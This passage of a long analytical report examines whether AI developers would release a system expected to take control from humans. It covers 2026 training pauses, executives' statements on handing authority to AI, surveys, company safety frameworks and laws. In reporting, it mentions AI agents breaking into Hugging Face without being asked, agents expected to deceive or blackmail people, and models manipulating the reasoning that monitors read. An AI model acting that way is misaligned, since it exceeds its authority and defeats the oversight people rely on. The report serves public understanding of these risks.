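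Whichever figure is right, a rival's progress matters less when the problem is a fault in one model. If another company builds a model as capable as GPT-6.1 Astra that stays within its instructions, OpenAI will have lost some customers by holding Astra back, but the hold will still serve a purpose. Mythos was dangerous because of its skill, so an equally skilled rival model would bring the same danger. A system that could dominate humans would combine the two problems, because it would need both the ability to take control and a tendency to do so. A rival would certainly reproduce the ability, but not necessarily the tendency.

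Rivals keep releasing models while a developer holds back. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI stopped training, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day OpenAI called off GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic had presumably planned both launches long before. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI has complained that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies keep comparable standards, which means it has to guess q in the worked example on rivals.

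Short pauses also reduce risk only slightly if research continues at its usual pace. In the earlier example, where a 20% risk halves every two years, waiting 11 days lowers it to 19.8% and waiting six weeks lowers it to 19.2%. At the fastest rate in Bostrom's scenario, which applies just after a dangerous system first exists, six weeks would lower it to about 17.4%. The pauses of 2026 reduced risk by more than this only if the companies used them to fix specific faults, as OpenAI says it did in September.

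Anthropic's delay comes before the model exists, when Bostrom thinks a pause does the least good. There is still a reasonable case for the timing, because nobody can steal a model's weights or lose control of it before training starts, so a company that wants better safeguards should put them in place first. OpenAI's trouble with models in training and testing strengthens that case.

### What the delays cost

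Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead, and OpenAI says its September pause did real harm to its competitive position. Neither company has published a figure for these losses. OpenAI probably lost little by withholding GPT-2 in 2019 and much more by withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had been about to sell.

Investors did not treat Anthropic's latest delay as a disaster. The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day the essay appeared. But Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, because MSCI was adding them to its global indexes. The shares had also fallen a long way since they began trading on 19 November, when the company's value reached $2 trillion, so part of the rise may have been a recovery. Investors may also have welcomed a sign that Anthropic was avoiding the kind of incident that had embarrassed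 OpenAI.

Developers may lose more progress from each week of delay as their work speeds up. If METR is right that Anthropic now develops its models twice as fast as a year ago, it would lose as much progress in a six-week stop now as in a 12-week stop then. Rivals that are speeding up in the same way would gain correspondingly more during the stop.

What these developers gave up is small compared with what a company would lose by permanently withholding a superintelligence. Anthropic and OpenAI gave up weeks or months and could expect to sell the same model, or a better one, later. Their restraint was more like the 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research than South Africa's dismantling of its nuclear bombs.

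### Holds that outsiders cannot see

Anthropic's delay also shows how hard it is for outsiders to check a pause. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside the company saw the original November date. Outsiders also won't see when pretraining begins in January. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong post about the essay, wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and was moving on to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway.

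Another reader replied that somebody inside would expose a fake pause. Anthropic had also disclosed in the prospectus it filed on 26 October that it had recently put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. A company that makes a false statement in a prospectus risks legal trouble, so even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something. A third reader thought the company would not throw away its reputation for such a minor gain, unless superintelligence was only a few months off. That is a good reason to believe this announcement, but it also suggests that concern for reputation may not restrain a developer deciding whether to release a superintelligent AI.

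Companies may also hold models back without telling anyone. Anthropic withheld Mythos for about two months before it said so in April. If it had solved the problem in March, outsiders might never have heard about the hold. A company has reasons to keep quiet, since an announcement shows rivals what is possible and regulators what to worry about. It also has reasons to announce a hold that makes it look responsible, particularly before selling shares. The public record therefore probably misses some real restraint and makes some of the holds it includes look more responsible than they were. If a developer had already secretly locked away a system because it expected the system to dominate its creators, outsiders would not know.

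## Testimony and surveys: what leaders, staff and the public say

Outsiders can't see a developer's secret decisions, but they can listen to the people who might have to make them. In autumn 2026 several of these people, most of whom also had products or shares to sell, argued in public about whether humans should ever hand authority to AI.

### Leaders who reject a handover

Sam Altman has taken one of the firmest positions in favour of human control of AI. The National's *‘No room for debate’ over human control of AI, says Sam Altman* (2026) quotes him telling a conference in Abu Dhabi on 2 November that there "should not be a handoff to AI". Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d’Anthropic se défend de vouloir “céder le libre arbitre humain”* (2026) reports that on 16 November he said curing cancer would be a terrible sales pitch if people had to live like Labradors in return, pampered by machines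 but with no say in their future.

He has also come closer than most executives to answering the question about release. The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation* reports that he told Politico the world should accept "some bad things happening" in exchange for AI's benefits, but that he would not accept "really catastrophic risk", such as a serious loss of control to AI. Taken strictly, that rules out releasing a system he expected to dominate humans. But he gave no probability, and a developer that promises never to accept a catastrophic risk can still decide, for each new model, that the risk is too small to count.

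Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, gave a fuller argument on X on 22 November, after an Anthropic mathematician announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* summarises it. Wang thinks AI is already intelligent enough to surpass people in every field and lacks only practical things such as specialist know-how and experiments. He expects it to automate AI research, which he considers far easier than proving the Riemann hypothesis. He finds it hard to imagine people controlling an AI that improves itself without limits, or one 1,000 times as capable as they are, so he thinks what people do in the next year matters enormously. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he wrote, as quoted in NDTV's *Meta AI Chief Alexandr Wang Warns Of 'Superintelligence'* (2026).

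If Wang is right, nobody should build an AI 1,000 times as capable as people until someone knows how to control it, though he doesn't draw that conclusion himself. He wants the industry to leave its "default path", but as The Free Press Journal points out, he doesn't say whether Meta is on it. The next day he defended Meta's record in a post that ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months and that Mark Zuckerberg had called on all labs to devote most of their computing power to customers instead of self-improving AI. If companies did this, it would slow the approach to superintelligence, but serving customers is also how Meta, with its billions of users, makes money.

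Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, explains why good intentions might not be enough. In *The Silent Consensus*, an OpenAI essay that gives only his own views, he imagines a company whose AI does research, negotiates contracts and allocates capital better than any human. If human managers only slow the company down, its owners have a strong reason to remove them. Once competitors do the same, people lose their leading role in commerce without anyone having decided this. Ball thinks many people in the technology industry quietly expect something like this, and he doesn't welcome it.

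Ball's reasoning implies that a chief executive could sincerely oppose a handover while selling the products that cause it. Altman seems to accept part of this. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports him saying that companies trying to prevent a handover must allow for competitive pressure and for both accidental and deliberate transfers of control. OpenAI has also softened its plan to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. Altman and the company's chief scientist now describe a "tandem" of people and machines, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. This change of plan is better evidence than a speech, though OpenAI could reverse it.

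Leaders give up little by making these speeches. Altman told his Abu Dhabi audience that he couldn't believe his view on human control set OpenAI apart from other AI companies, "but it does". OpenAI had just made agreements with Abu Dhabi on energy, education, investment and government, so he was describing a selling point as well as a principle.

### Tasks but not government

Altman seemed to mean Anthropic. Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reported on 25 November that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Her sources described a consensus among some employees that people will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority rather than fight to keep it. These employees reason that once statistics show machines drive more safely than people, it makes sense for people to drive much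 less. Similarly, if AI could cure diseases and prevent disasters better than anyone, they think refusing to give it control would be irrational and perhaps unethical.

Mills also cited an old internal slide, which came out in a lawsuit, containing the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box". Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* attributes the slide to Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, and gives more of its wording, in which the phrase appears in brackets inside a question about the company's vision for a better world. The phrase could easily have been a joke and is weak evidence of anyone's plans.

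Amodei's own remarks are better evidence because he made them in public. Mills lists four:

- In a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps using values derived from human ones.
- In November 2024 he said that AI systems could come to lead research groups and give orders to humans.
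- In February 2026 he told *The New York Times* that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would really want to turn decisions over to AI.
- The same month he told CBS that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracy, if adversaries deployed them first.

He has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if an AI would make better decisions.

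Amodei replied on X within hours. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that AI should answer to legitimate democratic processes (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). His main argument, set out in Infobae's *Ceder la gobernanza a la IA es una mala idea* (2026), compares government by AI with autocracy. Since ancient Greece and Rome, defenders of autocracy have claimed that it decides faster and more effectively than democracy. He argued that even if they were right, people should not give up self-determination for efficiency, and that the same objection applies word for word to government by AI.

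Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects surrendering human free will to AI but is more favourable to handing over tasks. An Axios follow-up, reprinted by Ya Libnan as *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), quotes his examples of driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software, where giving AI more freedom could save many lives. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* reports that he thinks governments, companies, individuals and society at large should decide together how much autonomy to allow for each use. Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him.

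Much of the report and the denial can both be true. In the remarks Mills quotes, Amodei never said that people should give up their free will, and her sources were mostly describing what employees believe. But the Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* notes that he didn't address his earlier remarks, and Axios told Castro that it stood by its reporting.

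Letting a machine drive a car is clearly handing over a task rather than government, but the distinction is much less clear for a weapon. Deciding whom to kill is one of the gravest things a government does, and Amodei thought democracies might have to let machines do it if their enemies did so first. He may expect elected leaders to keep command of the war as a whole, but his reasoning is still that of the race models.

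AI research is just as hard to classify. Amodei conceded that people "may want limits" on AI that builds its own successors, and that Claude could not safely build one frontier model after another on its own. He didn't say where the limits should be. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic told investors in its IPO filing that every Claude model speeds up work on its successor, and that in September more than nine in ten additions to the company's code came from Claude. An engineer could reasonably describe every piece of that work as a task. But if the staff could no longer follow it, they would have handed over the design of the next system without deciding to. A line between reversible and irreversible decisions might be more useful than Amodei's.

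Obsolete objects that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build AI that replaces human labour, and that Amodei has already decided this for everyone. When CBS asked him in September whether he would give the technology to the government, he said he would consider some kind of joint governance by democratically elected governments, which "would be the work of years". But he has also written that powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027. If he is right about both, Anthropic might have to make the first decision about such a system before joint governance is in place.

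### AI as a defence against AI

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also wants humans to stay in control of the future. But he writes in *An Alien Mind* (6 September 2026) that the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need to defend against other AI. He warns that models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and that people will instruct some of them to do harm. Those models may go further than their operators intended. He expects some agents to pursue their own goals and to bargain with people, trick them or blackmail them, and he says AI may also help someone design a pathogen. He concludes that the world will need powerful, aligned AI to secure its infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new protections.

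He adds that the need for defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness", and racing at all costs seems absurd to him given the stakes. He also explains why OpenAI might not notice that its defender was untrustworthy. The company mainly checks a model by reading its written reasoning, but this check is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise, they are getting better at manipulating their reasoning, and they can do more without writing any reasoning down. He believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

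A chief scientist gains little by telling customers that his company hasn't solved its central safety problem, so this admission deserves more weight than a promise to keep humans in control. Mowshowitz (2026) calls the essay an excellent warning in a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind*. But Key4biz's *Capo scienziato di OpenAI avverte* argues that OpenAI warns of a race it is helping to lead, then offers more advanced AI as the remedy.

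Pachocki's argument is a much stronger case for building a powerful system than for releasing one. A developer can use a model to find software flaws and share the fixes while keeping the model to itself or a few partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The argument also applies only to an "aligned" system. A developer that expects its system to dominate humans gains nothing by using it to protect them, unless the system it protects them from would be worse. Tan's "saviour premium" covers that case, and developers are likely to overestimate how much safer their own systems are.

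Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is also unusually frank about the pressure to race. OpenAI directs its research towards AI that can improve itself because he sees this as the only way to stay at the frontier. He adds that this doesn't mean he thinks researchers should collectively speed up.

### People who would accept successors

A few well-known thinkers don't regard the end of human rule as a loss. A developer who agreed with them might release a system knowing that it would take over.

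Hans Moravec thought of intelligent machines as humanity's descendants. In *Mind Children* (1988), he expected people to benefit from the machines' work for a while and then fade away like aged parents. He thought little would have to be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about the people who made them. Hugo de Garis, another AI researcher, argued in *The Artilect War* (2005) that building godlike machines could be the greatest thing humans ever do, and he largely sided with the people he called Cosmists, who would build them. He also predicted that opponents would fight to stop the Cosmists, in a war that might kill billions.

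More recently, Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, urged people to prepare for AI successors instead of resisting them in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025, he argued that nobody governs humanity as a whole or can settle how the world should be run, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable. He added that people could choose to see these successors as their offspring and be proud of them.

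The evidence about Larry Page, Google's co-founder, is second-hand. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes a party at which Page argued with Elon Musk. Page said that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in the evolution of the universe, and accused Musk of being "speciesist" for putting carbon-based life ahead of silicon-based life. Musk has told a similar story, but he isn't a neutral source, because he has used it to explain why he helped to found OpenAI as a rival to Google. Page doesn't seem to have given his own account in public. If the story is accurate, it matters because Page and Sergey Brin have long held most of the votes at Google's parent company. Still, a view he argued at a party doesn't show that he would approve a release.

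Even if Sutton is right that succession is inevitable, it doesn't have to be good or happen soon. Someone who cares about the distant future has very little reason to hurry, because even a long delay would lose only a tiny share of that future's value, while choosing the wrong successor could lose nearly all of it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined a civilisation full of technological marvels in which nobody was conscious, and most people who welcome AI successors would presumably count that as a disaster too. A successionist who took this risk seriously would want to know a lot about a system before letting it take over, which would require much of the same testing that a developer worried about alignment would do.

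The charge of speciesism is also weaker than it sounds, because a person can object to losing control of their life without believing that biological beings are worth more than artificial ones. If a cleverer neighbour took your house, you would have grounds to object whether the neighbour was human or machine. The comparison with children fails for a similar reason, because parents don't get to decide that their children will govern other families.

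These replies might not persuade a developer who thinks greater intelligence is valuable in itself, whatever it does. Nobody knows how many people at frontier AI companies hold this view, since saying so in public would badly hurt their employer's business.

Musk's own position is hard to classify. At the launch of his company's Grok 4 model in July 2025, he asked whether AI would be good or bad for humanity and said it would most likely be good. He added that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the idea that, even if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. Together, the remarks sound resigned and curious, though people who quote only the second make him sound as though he would welcome disaster. They are still uncomfortable to hear from someone launching a model, and they recall the scientists at Los Alamos who told Rotblat that they stayed to see whether the calculations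 were right. More recently, Mills writes, Musk has repeated his view that superintelligence will leave people "like pet Labradors", though he also backs technology to augment the human brain.

### People who would forbid it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want nobody to build superintelligence. Their argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) begins with the claim that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, which Pachocki also believes. Training rewards a system for how it behaves, so it can end up with strange aims that happened to produce good behaviour during training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which shaped people to eat and reproduce, though people went on to invent artificial sweeteners and contraception. They argue that a superintelligence with such aims would have uses for the world's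 resources that left no room for humans, and would be powerful enough to take them. Developers would also get only one attempt, because every earlier test would be on a system that couldn't yet take over.

They therefore want an international ban, with states monitoring advanced chips and using force if necessary to uphold it. They don't think one careful company stopping alone would help much.

Critics of the book reply that today's models have learned some of what their trainers intended, which has no parallel in human evolution, and that developers may get many attempts if capabilities rise gradually. Both sides can cite the incidents of 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being asked to, but, as Pachocki notes, they followed a rule against manipulating people.

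A developer convinced by Yudkowsky and Soares would be almost certain of ruin and so would have almost no selfish reason to release first, as in the race models. Their disagreement with Pachocki is therefore largely about how likely a powerful system is to be aligned. He thinks it might be, and that it could then be useful as a defence, while they consider that extremely unlikely with current methods.

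### What researchers and staff believe

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In each survey, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that the long-run effects of AI would be extremely bad, on the level of human extinction.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in January 2024, reports a 2023 survey with 2,778 respondents. One question, close to the one at issue here, was about the chance that future AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the average about 16%. Other respondents got a version limited to disasters caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The two medians can't both be right, because the broader question already includes disasters from loss of control. Mentioning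 a specific cause probably made the danger easier to imagine. The answers are rough impressions rather than measurements.

Only about 15% of the researchers contacted replied to the survey. Depending on the wording of the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Those respondents alone make up 6% to 8% of everyone contacted, so more than a tiny fringe shares the concern, but the survey can't show exactly how common it is. The answers are also three years old, and most respondents have no say in what a company releases.

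Some executives have given higher figures. Musk put the chance of annihilation at about 20% in early 2025, and Amodei said that September that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". By the simple formula for a developer without a rival, release has a positive expected value if catastrophe is less than (1 − p)/p times as bad as success is good:

| Estimate | Chance of catastrophe | Release pays if the loss is less than |
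|---|---|---|
| Median researcher, 2023 | 5% | 19 times the gain |
| Median researcher asked about loss of control, 2023 | 10% | 9 times the gain |
| Musk, 2025 | 20% | 4 times the gain |
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | 3 times the gain |

Most people would say that human extinction is at least three times as bad as a successful AI is good. So an executive who believes the 25% figure and keeps building presumably expects to reduce the risk before release, or thinks a rival would do worse. Amodei has made both arguments. But these figures describe how AI might turn out for the world, and no executive has published an estimate for a particular system awaiting release.

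Staff have sounded more alarmed than the median researcher. Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", according to The Straits Times. *OpenAI’s ‘Alien Mind’ Essay, & Asimov’s Three Laws* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and the industry the same month, having estimated that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. Resigning takes more conviction than posting a warning, so his departure is strong evidence that he meant what he said, though not that he was right.

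Parekh also places Coxon, Pachocki and Amodei among more than a thousand researchers, apparently the signatories of a letter from AI company staff in July 2026. This self-selected count gives a minimum number of people willing to sign, but it can't be turned into a percentage, because those who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared for their jobs or never seen the letter. The same is true of the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, which has well over 100,000 signatures from the general public. Signing also commits people to very little. Altman and Amodei both continued to build AI after signing a one-sentence statement in 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

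### What the public wants

The Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults in late September and early October 2025. It found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. In January 2025, YouGov polled 2,344 British adults for the campaign group Control AI. Of these, 60% would ban AI smarter than humans and 87% would make developers prove that their systems are safe before release.

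Both organisations that paid for these polls campaign for restrictions, and they chose the questions. "Proven safe" is a demanding standard that hardly anyone would oppose in the abstract, and respondents weren't told about the harm a delay might do, such as making cures arrive later. The American figure also combines people who want to wait with people who never want superhuman AI, and the two groups would disagree once a developer claimed to have proof of safety. Still, the gap between 64% and 5% is too wide for wording alone to explain.

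Polls from 2026 mostly concern more immediate matters. Castro cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community and 77% worried that AI data centres would raise electricity costs, and a USC Annenberg survey from November that found broad support for more oversight. People can oppose a data centre because of noise or their electricity bill, so these polls are weak evidence of public views on superintelligence. They do help explain why executives have started to talk about human control. Mills reports that some AI leaders fear that talk of handing over decisions is fuelling a backlash. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, a possible presidential candidate, told Axios that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

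Pollsters also didn't ask the British and American respondents about rivals. Someone who wants nobody to build superintelligence might still want their own country to build it first if another country was about to. A pollster could test this by asking half of a sample whether a company should release an AI that it expects to take control from humans, and asking the other half the same question but adding that a less careful foreign rival is six months behind.

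## Documents: company policies, laws and agreements that bear on the decision

Most people in the polls wanted a developer to prove that superhuman AI is safe before releasing it. Whether anyone can require this depends on what companies have promised in writing, what governments can forbid and what developers have agreed with each other. The useful questions about these texts are who can refuse a release, on what grounds, and whether they can still refuse once a rival has gone ahead.

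### What the companies have promised

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains an unusually generous promise to rivals. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. In the race models, a promise like this raises the value of coming second, so developers have less reason to hurry. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough, and it still competes with Anthropic and Google. The promise also doesn't cover careless rivals, which are the kind that make developers rush.

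OpenAI's working rules are in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before deployment for any model with "High" capability, meaning it could make existing routes to severe harm easier. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes, and also needs safeguards during development. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems by itself, or attack well-protected targets with little or no human guidance.

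The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical skills, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. An AI's abilities to act alone for long periods, copy itself, underperform on purpose and undermine safeguards are more closely related to domination, but these were only "research categories", for which OpenAI was still developing tests. The framework therefore set no threshold at which skill at undermining safeguards would stop a release.

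In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases, like those for aircraft and nuclear plants, as a goal. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, adds a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to outsiders.

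In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, from February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, includes the change in a list of complaints that appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

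Anthropic now relies more on risk reports and on public goals with target dates. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one such goal. In February 2026, the company set a target of January 2027 for building an internal method of breaking its own safeguards that would match the combined efforts of all the outsiders in its reward programme. It had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, and it finished in October. This work is useful, but a company can miss a goal and still release its next model.

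Anthropic can also redefine its danger thresholds. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research. By 10 November, the company had changed its prospectus from saying that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for greatly accelerated AI development to saying that it "has met" it, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). That article is a Swedish summary of other organisations' reports, so the quoted wording may not be exact. Amodei later called the delay to Anthropic's next model voluntary, which suggests that passing the threshold didn't oblige the company to stop anything.

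Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lists "critical capability levels" in several fields. In the September 2025 version, the company says it will review a safety case before releasing a model that has reached one of these levels. It says it will do the same before large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the overall danger had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

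Other developers have written similar clauses. A footnote in Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

Such clauses make sense when the danger is misuse. If criminals can already write malware with a rival's unguarded model, a company that keeps its own model locked protects few people and sends customers to the careless rival. The argument is much weaker for a system that might dominate humans, because releasing a second such system adds another chance of disaster. If a rival's released system has a 30% risk of taking control, and the developer's own adds an independent 10% risk, the total rises to 37%. Under OpenAI's own conditions, an increase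 of seven percentage points should rule out the release, provided the company judges the risk honestly.

Once every developer has such a clause, the least careful one sets the standard for all. Suppose five companies each block 99% of attempts at misuse, and one drops to 80%. The other four can drop to 81% and still call their safeguards stronger. OpenAI's wording at least keeps them from going lower unless the least careful company weakens its safeguards again.

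The clauses also differ in what triggers them. OpenAI's requires an actual release, while Anthropic's 2024 footnote also applied when a rival was about to pass the threshold. If two companies both used wording like Anthropic's, each could cite the other's plans before either had done anything. A condition that requires a developer to stop only if it has a significant lead is weaker still, because two developers who are level could both continue, even if both would gladly stop together.

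A clause about rivals can also encourage restraint, because a company gains little by releasing early if it knows its competitors will respond within weeks. This applies only when competitors have time to respond, as they do with ordinary products, and they would not have that time if a system settled the outcome as soon as it was released.

Calvin's list also includes an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". If the company believes that, it has a reason to match any rival's pace. But Amodei writes in a footnote to his November essay that Anthropic can influence the industry without leading it, though less strongly. He hopes to start a "Race to the Top", in which good practices attract staff and customers, pressing other companies to copy them. He says companies almost always become more interested in a practice when recruits who turned them down tell them it was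 why they chose Anthropic.

In the same essay, Amodei comes close to saying what a developer would do. He rejects a pause because authoritarian states might build AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he thinks developers can build it safely. On the last point he adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The promise has no exception for rivals, although his worry about authoritarian states gives a reason to keep building. He made it in an essay, so nobody can enforce it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic would find out if it couldn't build AI safely, and would then stop.

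### Who can refuse inside the company

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board ranks above both. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured terms that let this committee order safety measures, including halting a release. In its November post, OpenAI says that the advisory group "may" review its decisions and the committee may oversee them. That describes a power to intervene, which is weaker than a requirement that the committee approve every release.

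OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The dispute wasn't about a particular release, but it showed that staff acting together can force a board to reverse a decision it has the legal authority to make. They could presumably use the same power to stop a release.

Anthropic gave a similar role to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. The trustees can't veto a release themselves. They would have to appoint directors who would, which is a slow process if the launch is only days away. Under the design Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could also change the Trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

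Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, it has many more owners who want a return. As a public benefit corporation, it may weigh the public's interests against theirs. Its directors could lawfully give up profit to avoid a catastrophe, but that legal form doesn't require them to.

According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Anthropic says in the prospectus for its flotation that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". This means investors had no promise of restraint to rely on. Lawyers often add such lines so that investors can't sue over a change of plan, so it doesn't prove that Amodei's essays are insincere.

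### Outsiders with a pass

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access employees have. In November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. They can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems to the extent each evaluation requires, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR, for example, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

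The assessors have less access than OpenAI promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that nobody can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

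Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't suppress a finding for being unfavourable, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

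None of these groups can block a release, but they can make the risk better known, first to the developer and then to everyone else. Their reports might also calm a race, because a company that trusts an outside account of its rival's safeguards has less reason to assume they are weak. OpenAI copied Anthropic's commitment, which gives some support to Amodei's idea of a Race to the Top. But OpenAI copied the announcement more fully than the substance, and thezvi, in a post on Amodei's essay, doubts that any of the companies has granted employee-like access, partly because they have trade secrets to protect.

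### What governments can stop

Among these laws, the European Union's AI Act gives officials the strongest powers. Developers of the largest general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which under the accompanying code of practice include loss of control. They don't need a licence, but the European Commission can require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since August 2026 it can also fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Most of these duties apply only if a company puts its model on the European market, so the Act largely doesn't cover a developer that only uses a model inside its own offices in California. Withdrawing a model from Europe also wouldn't protect Europeans if it had already taken control elsewhere.

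California's SB 53 does cover internal use. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model and send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also report serious incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The state can't forbid a release, but it can fine developers up to $1 million per violation, a negligible sum for a company worth $2 trillion.

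Under SB 53, the state can penalise a developer for breaking its published framework, but the developer chooses what to publish. Anthropic wrote a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" for SB 53 alongside its scaling policy. Calvin complains that this framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment, which, if true, would make the document enforceable under SB 53 weaker than the scaling policy.

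New York came closer to regulating the decision to release a model. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version agreed with the governor, the RAISE Act, dropped this ban. It takes effect in January 2027 and relies on disclosure, much as California's law does.

Governments can also sue after an incident. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, describing the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A successful suit would make carelessness more expensive for the company, as liability does in Tan's model, but this works only if both the court and the company survive the disaster.

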